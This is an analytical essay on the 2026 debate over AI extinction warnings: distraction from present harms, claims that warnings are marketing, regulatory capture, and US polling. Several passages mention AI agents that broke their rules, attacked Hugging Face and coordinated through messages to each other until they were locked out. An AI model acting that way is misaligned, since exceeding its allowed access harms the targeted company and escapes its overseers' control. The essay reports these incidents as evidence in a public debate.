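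Better figures exist for the first wave of extinction warnings, in 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and conclude that the evidence for it is weak. They rely partly on an analysis of Google searches, social media followers and grants from the end of 2023. Neither work is neutral, because the person who did the analysis worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

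The analysis was meant to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. In its estimates, searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose along with searches about existential risk. For most other topics, including algorithmic bias, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk. The analysis treated copyright as the only possible exception, but its figures also show a smaller fall, of about 0.1, for "AI ethics". The method assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which its author admitted was unrealistic. Critics of extinction talk also gained followers faster during the spring of 2023, but greater interest in critics may not lead anyone to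 do more about present harms.

Grants are more direct evidence of action. The table compares the grants that two large American foundations made to three organisations concerned with present harms in 2021 and 2023. Each amount is divided by the number of years the grant was meant to cover.

| Recipient | Foundation | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $114,000 | $443,000 |
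| DAIR, Gebru's research institute | Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a timetable. However, the 2023 figures show no new grant to DAIR from the MacArthur Foundation, which had given it $1 million in 2021.

These figures rule out a collapse in funding during 2023, but they can't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these grants may have been under consideration before the pause letter. The boom in AI after ChatGPT probably increased donations of every kind, so funding for present harms could have grown in dollars while shrinking as a share of what donors spent on AI.

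### What lawmakers did

The claim that extinction talk distracts lawmakers matters most, because laws can protect people whether or not the public is paying attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

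Some evidence from 2023 supports the critics. Three of the four sessions on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to extinction or catastrophe. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend the organisers by pointing out that a climate summit gives more time to global warming than to air pollution.

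But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same autumn, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said this was partly because the bill overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might do as much damage.

California's next round of laws looks less like a competition between present harms and catastrophic risks. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. In Washington, Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent,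 including images made with AI. Trump signed it in May 2025. Four months earlier, he had revoked Biden's order because he thought there was too much regulation, removing its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models.

A decision in Britain fits the distraction claim better, though there is little reason to blame talk of extinction for it. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An expert body with limited staff had set aside some present harms for risks that ministers considered more serious. But the new priorities included fraud and child abuse images as well as biological weapons, and the name change was mainly about national security.

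Parliament's human rights inquiry is harder to interpret. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns about extinction, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its members had "a very hard job" separating existential risks from "the mundane issues" of privacy, bias and unemployment. Those issues are not mundane to the people they harm, and critics could fairly quote the word as evidence that extinction talk distracts from present harms. But the committee was still investigating those harms.

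Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, used to accept the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinion, which the experiments tested, from the coalitions that influence policy, but he didn't think those coalitions had been distracted either. He said that since Biden's order, each camp had often benefited from the other's efforts, although the two were generally unwilling to work together.

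None of this proves that extinction talk displaced no work on present harms. A legislature that passed five laws on those harms might otherwise have passed six. But critics who say that extinction talk distracts lawmakers should be able to name a bill that stalled or an investigation that a regulator dropped because of it, and they rarely do. Gebru makes a somewhat different complaint in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that technology leaders talk about superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems" and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws won't apply to them. Her complaint, like the marketing claim, is about the companies' motives.

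### When the two worries go together

The two camps agree on more remedies than their dispute suggests. Gebru and colleagues supported several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed two years earlier. They also wanted companies to disclose how they build their systems and take responsibility for what those systems produce, and most people who fear extinction would welcome both measures.

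*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse even without superintelligence, which is a theoretical reason to treat the two worries together. If AI-made misinformation destroys trust in public health advice, for example, a country will find it harder to contain an engineered virus.

Experts don't divide neatly into camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6 percent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so even the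 leading worries were far from a consensus. The percentages don't show how many experts chose both a present harm and a catastrophic one.

Some critics of the industry worry about both extinction and present harms. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, says that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it drives us extinct, and asks why private companies should have such power over the future. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that when companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth.

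There are still trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a regulator worried about today's models might require developers to remove biased and abusive material from their training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless. Conversely, a pause could buy time to make future systems safe, but it would do nothing for a woman whose job application an existing program has just rejected.

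How to settle such trade-offs depends on how likely extinction is, and we can't estimate that from evidence about distraction. In 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote that we were not on a path towards machines that surpass human intelligence. If that were right, any time spent on extinction would be wasted, even if it took no attention from present harms. That position is much harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is close to right, even a real loss of attention to present harms might be worth accepting, though the people who bore that loss would be entitled to ask why it had to fall on them.

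Jacobin and Gebru et al. also argue that exaggerating what AI can do encourages people to trust it where they shouldn't, for instance in hospitals or in war. Extinction talk could then add to present harms even if it took no attention away from them. This is a reasonable worry about warnings that present AI as all-knowing. It applies much less to warnings based on cases where AI behaved badly, because a story about agents that broke their rules gives people little reason to trust them.

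The attack on Hugging Face harmed a real company, and it is also some of the best evidence that people worried about losing control of AI have. A rule requiring developers to report such incidents promptly would help the next victim, whether legislators voted for it out of concern about present harms or about loss of control.

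## The claim that extinction warnings are marketing

Timnit Gebru accuses technology leaders of talking about superintelligence to avoid oversight. A more common accusation is that extinction warnings are advertising for AI companies. Jacob Coxon anticipated this accusation and denied it in his resignation post.

The accusation usually combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
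|---|---|
| **Intent:** companies issue the warnings as advertising | Internal plans, instructions to staff, or warnings that come only when they pay |
| **Effect:** the warnings bring in customers, investors or staff, whatever anyone intended | More sales, investment or job applications than there would have been without the warnings |
| **Falsehood:** the warnings are therefore untrue | Facts about what AI can do and how well people can control it |

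Falsehood doesn't follow from intent or effect. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglary and plans its advertisements around it, but burglars exist. (The comparison is kind to AI companies, which would be selling the burglar as well.)

A motive to exaggerate does make a warning weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a disinterested expert would warn of extinction 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing that expert's warning should triple the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. A company that wants publicity might warn 60 percent of the time in either case, so hearing its warning should leave the estimate at 5 percent.

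The estimate should fall below 5 percent only if the company is more likely to give the warning when the danger is not real than when it is. That could happen, because a company with a disappointing product may need publicity most. But companies whose models now write most of their code fit that description poorly.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A critic engages in criti-hype when they repeat a seller's claims about what a product can do and then object to the consequences.

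*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating "Impossible AI" in the United States, gives the example of software sold as able to recognise emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. His objection assumes that the software works, which supports the manufacturers' main claim and may help them sell the software for uses that no law yet covers.

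Vinsel has mostly criticised people outside the companies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint about academics who denounce the harms of technology in public but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet. Coxon and Evan Hubinger worked on the technology they warn about, so Vinsel's term does not quite fit them. But the warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI will be extremely powerful, which the companies also tell investors.

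A warning is criti-hype only if the product is weaker than the critic thinks. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore assumes that the warning exaggerates, so the label can't be used to show that it does.

Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin essay, makes the separate argument that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say it has a "goal" because that predicts its outputs well, but he thinks they are wrong to treat this goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as survival.

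Seymour's argument is the right kind because it is about the machines, not anyone's motives. But a system can affect the world without having goals, as a thermostat does when it heats a room. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have had no goals in Seymour's sense, but the company still had to lock them out. Seymour also says that a model doesn't actively persist over time, yet those agents kept a joint effort going for days by leaving each other messages.

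### Who would buy it?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone means them to. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that AI companies are worth so much that they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species.

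The marketing claim does not easily explain Hubinger's warning. He said that AI could kill everyone, but also that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and only the first statement is flattering. An advertiser would have written that the technology was immensely powerful and that only Anthropic knew how to control it. A business that lets an AI answer its email wants the AI to follow instructions, and stories about agents that break rules give the business a reason to wait.

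Investors may react differently from customers. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents and disaster win press coverage and impress potential investors. This makes some financial sense, because if AI kills everyone, an investor who bought government bonds will be no better off than one who bought shares in an AI company. Someone who cares only about returns can therefore ignore the chance of extinction and pay for the chance that the technology is as powerful as its makers fear. They would still have to worry about smaller disasters, which could bankrupt one company but not the others.

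The warnings probably help most with recruiting. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who advises OpenAI, told AP that doomsday arguments are "very tempting for the frontier labs" because they help to recruit "certain types of folks", ABC News reported. Someone who believes AI will determine whether humanity survives has a strong reason to join the company that seems most careful, perhaps for less pay. Even admitting that there is no plan can attract such people, because they may hope to find one. But employees who believe the warnings may later resign in public, as Coxon did.

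Ball is concerned more with authority than with sales. He argues that the supposed danger of AI adds to the industry's myth of brilliant men, because only a genius could make something so dangerous. He also thinks the companies have promoted themselves so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If so, they are not knowingly spreading a false story.

Ball says the real argument against the warnings is about framing, not probabilities. But if Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, it hardly matters that the people who share it like to appear clever.

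### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the stories about commercial motives "clearly false". One of his main arguments is that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

People feared that AI could kill us well before 2026, so nobody invented the fear to sell shares that year. In 1999, before companies were selling chatbots, Nick Bostrom was warning an email list about superintelligence and what it might do with our atoms. In 2022, Hubinger said that an AI which thought it could kill us would probably do so.

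Critics were already making this accusation by 2023, when *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* described some who thought public warnings were a way to win the technological race or increase sales. Their usual target was Elon Musk, who kept developing AI despite his fears. The survey replied that commercial pressure makes the race hard to stop and that people should voice their concerns anyway. That explains how someone could sincerely warn about AI while building it, though it doesn't show that Musk was sincere.

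The early dates prove less than Alexander suggests, because a company can make use of an old fear. Seymour's essay for Jacobin points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, said that climate change was bad but wouldn't kill everyone, whereas AI could. At the time of these warnings, OpenAI had no product or revenue, but it was already raising money and needed researchers.

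Fear also gives people in the industry a reason to keep building. The argument is that if careful people hold back, careless people will build the same thing. Coxon described something similar from the inside, telling Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

Sincere fear of extinction can therefore be good for business without anyone planning it. Employees who share the fear can see the profitable course as the responsible one, and people tend to be less critical of conclusions that suit them. The industry also attracts people with this fear, because someone who thinks AI is just another kind of software is less likely to devote a career to building superintelligence. Agreement among insiders is thus weaker evidence of the danger than it seems, even if all of them are sincere.

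### What Coxon gave up

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he kept none of them. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares.

Coxon still owns part of OpenAI, so he could profit if AI in general came to look more powerful. But he accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, which he probably wouldn't have done if he wanted to raise its value. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right, and it is little evidence of the motives of the company he was leaving.

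Coxon's short stay at Anthropic also limits what he could have learned. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen there and found it difficult to tell how much he knew. Shultz doesn't trust Anthropic's leaders either, which is partly why the lack of detail was frustrating.

Hubinger's motives are harder to judge because he stayed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post as either a disastrous slip or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Seymour called the statement officially sanctioned. The wording can't show whether it was a slip or calculated, because Hubinger might have written the same words either way.

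The timing gave Anthropic a motive, since the company sold shares to the public on 19 November, about ten weeks after the post. But Hubinger was replying to Coxon. If the episode was a campaign, Anthropic needed an employee to resign, give up his shares and say publicly that the company was acting irresponsibly. It is easier to believe that Coxon acted on his own and that Hubinger agreed with him. Anthropic may have welcomed the attention afterwards, or been alarmed by it.

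The views of people who don't work for AI companies are a better test of the marketing claim. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, found Hubinger's estimate reasonable. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or of a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

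This is strong evidence against the idea that companies made up the danger. It doesn't confirm Hubinger's number, because the survey question included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. The academics also have some interest in the claim, since their field looks more important if it might decide the fate of humanity, but they had much less to gain from Anthropic's share price than the company did.

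### Do the warnings bring in money?

AI companies seem to prefer a friendlier message in their paid advertisements. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes promote using AI to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. If fear of extinction were a good way to sell subscriptions, one would expect advertisers to use it in their commercials.

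Some critics of the industry think the September warnings backfired as publicity. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, says the narrative "got a little out of hand" and made many people very frightened of things AI can't do. If he is right about the fear, the warnings may have driven customers away from the companies.

Ed Zitron also describes how extinction warnings could help companies escape blame. Coxon told CBS that the danger didn't look very different from *Terminator*. Zitron objects that such language presents AI as an unstoppable force, when it is software that large companies program badly and run on their own computers. People who blame a rogue machine may forget to blame the company that switched it on. His warning about language is fair, but when something goes wrong, a company that has publicly called its technology dangerous will also find it harder to say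 that nobody could have known.

The warnings may also have taken attention away from unwelcome news. On the day Coxon resigned, The Intercept published an investigation of AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon. The next day, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. Shultz thinks Coxon's post and a breakthrough in mathematics overshadowed both stories. This example is more specific than those critics of extinction talk usually give, but it isn't evidence that anyone planned the distraction. The second story came out after Coxon had posted, and the mathematics would have been news anyway.

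Serazio's argument about sales is based on what ought to impress people. To measure a warning's effect, researchers would have to compare what customers and investors did after it with what they would have done without it. They could show the warning to a random half of a group of business buyers and ask both halves what they would pay for the product. For recruiting, they could check whether job applications rose at a company after it issued a prominent warning, but did not rise at its rivals.

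Share prices are less useful. Anthropic had none in September because its shares were not yet publicly traded. According to the Associated Press, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, a little less than the $2 trillion Axios had mentioned and far more than the $965 billion of early September. But the warnings were only one of many things investors knew about the company. Without a proper comparison, the commercial benefit of the warnings is a reasonable guess, more so for investors and recruits than for customers.

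### Rules that only the largest companies can meet

The most popular version of the marketing claim, according to Alexander, is about regulatory capture. On this view, the companies want people to think AI is so dangerous that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with it. Vice President Vance probably had this in mind when he compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

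The charge makes economic sense because many costs of following a rule don't depend on a company's size. Suppose every developer of advanced AI had to spend $20 million a year on safety tests and audits. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. The large company might gladly pay, because the rule would take a much larger share of its smaller rivals' revenue.

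A slowdown could help the leading companies too. If everyone stopped training more powerful models, the companies with the best models would keep their lead and could go on selling them. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers made a related complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The warnings therefore exposed the companies to a lawsuit, which a marketing department would have wanted to avoid whatever the outcome.

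The warnings have also encouraged proposals that no AI company would design for its own benefit. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would ban what Coxon says OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build. Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". He is largely right about this one, because a company that frightens legislators can't be sure they will choose the remedy it prefers.

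But companies can believe in a danger and still lobby for the rule that suits them best. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for laws that both idealists and profiteers support. Baptists in the American South had sincere moral reasons for wanting to ban Sunday sales of alcohol, and bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. An AI company may have both kinds of motive, and its employees may disagree about which one they are acting on.

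Examining the rules a company asks for is therefore more useful than guessing at its sincerity. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks requires any company that trains a model above a very high threshold of computing power to report critical safety incidents, but only the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. That lightens the burden on start-ups without removing it. A licence that every developer had to buy would be more suspicious, especially if the leading companies had helped to write the conditions. But if dangerous models become cheap enough for a start-up to train, a regulator who cared only about safety would have to be just as strict with start-ups, and a large company hoping to keep them out of the market would ask for the same thing.

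## What people say they believe

Between October 2025 and October 2026, anywhere from 27 to 73 percent of Americans seemed to fear that AI would end humanity, depending on the poll. The range was this wide because pollsters asked different questions, not because public opinion changed that much in a year. Someone whose belief stayed the same could count as worried in one poll and unworried in the next.

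### "Concerned", "likely" and "moderate risk"

The polling company YouGov has the longest series of polls. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023), and it repeated the question five months before Jacob Coxon resigned (YouGov, 2026). In a poll for Yahoo News, YouGov instead asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) starts from that result. The online magazine The Argument polled voters for its piece *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

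Politico commissioned a poll from the firm Public First in the week after the resignation, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out two weeks later. The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) followed in October, with a poll by AP and the research organisation NORC.

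| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
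| Politico and Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP and NORC, published 8 October 2026 | Adults nationwide | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast |

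Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that AI has a little more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone should say no if a pollster asks whether this is likely. If the pollster asks how great the risk is, they would almost certainly call a one in ten chance of extinction at least moderate. They would also tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned. So this person belongs to the 63 percent and the 73 percent but not to the 53 percent or the 27 percent. YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", and this person could defend either answer.

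"Concerned" is the vaguest of these words. It can mean that someone expects the outcome, or only that they think it would be terrible, as nearly everyone thinks about extinction. Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival may never harm anybody. CBS polled Americans in the same week as Politico and asked about a milder outcome than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

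"Likely" should be a stricter test, but the two polls that used the word got 53 percent and 27 percent. Destroying humanity might leave survivors, while extinction does not, and registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general. Neither difference seems big enough to explain why one figure is about half the other. Many people probably have no settled view and work out an answer when asked.

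Other YouGov polls support this suspicion. In 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction and let people rate every one as likely, which made it easy to call any of them "somewhat likely". In that poll, 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons and 25 percent for an alien invasion. YouGov (2025) instead let people choose no more than three likeliest causes. Only 16 percent chose robots or AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war, 34 percent for climate change and 2 percent for aliens.

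Naming AI in a survey question may also affect the answers. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45 percent were concerned that AI would do so. Chance could explain the gap, but the first figure should be at least as high as the second, since AI is a technology.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison for Our World in Data, uses only surveys that recruit people at random, which excludes opt-in panels like YouGov's that anyone can join. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, it got 3 percent. Careless or joking respondents can inflate any unusual answer,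 so I would be wary of the 17 percent in Politico's online poll who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". But careless panellists can't explain the high totals in general, because Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers and got the highest total in the table.

Roser's main finding gives more reason to trust polls. Across five surveys with different wording, a majority was always negative about AI, though the wording affected its size. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 percent chose it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

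### What the September warnings changed

SmarterArticles quotes 53 percent from Yahoo's poll and 63 percent from Politico's, then writes that belief "rose on cue" in September. The ten-point difference can't measure a change in opinion, because Yahoo asked how likely the disaster was and Politico asked how risky it was.

The same mistake of reading separate polls as a series could produce the opposite conclusion. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 percent of voters in a January 2026 Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, and AP and NORC found 64 percent in October. The drop from May to October would suggest that Americans became less worried about the pace of AI after hearing that it might kill everyone.

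To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same way before and after them. Quinnipiac did this in March and late September, asking whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm fell from 55 to 53 percent, while the share who said more good was 34 percent both times. Chance could easily produce a two-point fall, so the polls show no clear shift in opinion.

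This is good evidence that the warnings did not turn people against AI in general, but weaker evidence about their views on extinction, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still fear what later systems will do.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race suits the purpose better. YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports another round from late 2024.

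| YouGov's question about the end of the human race | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March to April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by late 2024 but had recovered by spring 2026, before Coxon was publicly known. It rose by nine points, and sampling error could easily explain only about five. Anyone who compared a September 2026 figure with the late 2024 low would therefore credit the warnings with a rise that had already happened.

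YouGov reported rising worry about AI after the warnings. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain. So fear of AI's risks probably increased, even though Quinnipiac found no change in what people expect from AI day to day. YouGov's September comparison on extinction divides people by ideology and uses 2023 as its baseline, so it can't show how much of the change came in September.

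The clearest jump in any of these series came much earlier, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). ChatGPT had just become popular and the first wave of extinction warnings had just come out, so it is hard to say which people were reacting to. The figure has barely moved since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026.

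Gallup (2026) found that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in May 2026, about where it had been in 2023. This fits Casey Newton's view that the public was more willing to listen by September.

### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals had risen to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, at 44 percent. This left liberals 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned.

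Some of the 19-point rise among liberals probably happened after the spring. Liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, so a rise that size would add nearly five points to the national total, which in early April 2026 was still within two points of both 2023 figures. This inference is shaky because a five-point change is barely larger than the sampling error, and moderates may have become less worried. Even if it is right, the attack on Hugging Face also happened between April and September and may have contributed to the rise.

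Other polls also show a partisan division. Pew's survey in June found 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

President Trump's "hoax" posts can't have started the partisan split, though he may have widened it. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about technology ending the human race, 46 percent of Democrats were already concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. Liberals also had other reasons to grow more suspicious of AI, including technology executives' closeness to his administration, but these polls don't test any of the explanations.

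The division is easy to exaggerate. Politico was polling on the day Trump called the danger a hoax, and 60 percent of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. The split in YouGov's series may therefore be recent, or mostly about extinction.

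### A fear that few people put first

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. The magazine also reports that 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both.

Roughly 2 in 27 of the voters who expect extinction (7 percent) treat AI as a priority, compared with about 4 in 73 of everyone else (5 percent). Rounding makes both figures rough, but voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than other voters to care about AI as a political issue.

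People also worry much less about extinction than about AI's other dangers. In YouGov's poll from spring 2026, 18 percent of people were very concerned about the end of the human race. At least twice as many were very concerned about each of the 15 nearer harms in the same poll, from deepfakes (63 percent), which ranked first, and job losses (45 percent) to AI that reinforces society's biases (37 percent), which ranked last. The poll doesn't support the idea that fear of extinction has displaced concern about present harms. In another poll, reported by RealClearPolling, 29 percent of people chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, and 21 percent chose job losses.

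SmarterArticles adds that AI does not appear among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey, where healthcare came first. This is poor evidence of how much AI worries people, because Gallup wrote the list and respondents could not choose AI.

### Misuse, motives and remedies

Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after four decades of *Terminator* films, 52 percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents.

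The 52 percent who chose human misuse may still accept the extinction warnings. A person who imagines terrorists using AI to design a virus would choose misuse, and might well expect the virus to kill everyone. People also had to choose between two fears when they may have both, and CBS found that most people worry about AI acting on its own.

The public mostly rejects the claim that AI leaders' warnings of human extinction are marketing. In Politico's poll, about half of the respondents thought the leaders believe their warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were meant to make AI products look powerful or important. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74 percent have little or no trust in these leaders. The two results are compatible, since people can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

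Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico's poll offered two positions, and 48 percent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

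Agreement on regulation is much broader. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. YouGov had already found in the spring, before the warnings, that 75 percent wanted more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little.

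### Worry in richer countries

People outside the United States also use AI a great deal and distrust it. Gallup compared countries in September 2026 and found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, similarly found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

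Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's current effect on society is mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent positive.

These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show that people in Europe fear extinction more than people in Asia do. Comparing countries also doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, including how much people have to lose if machines take over office work.

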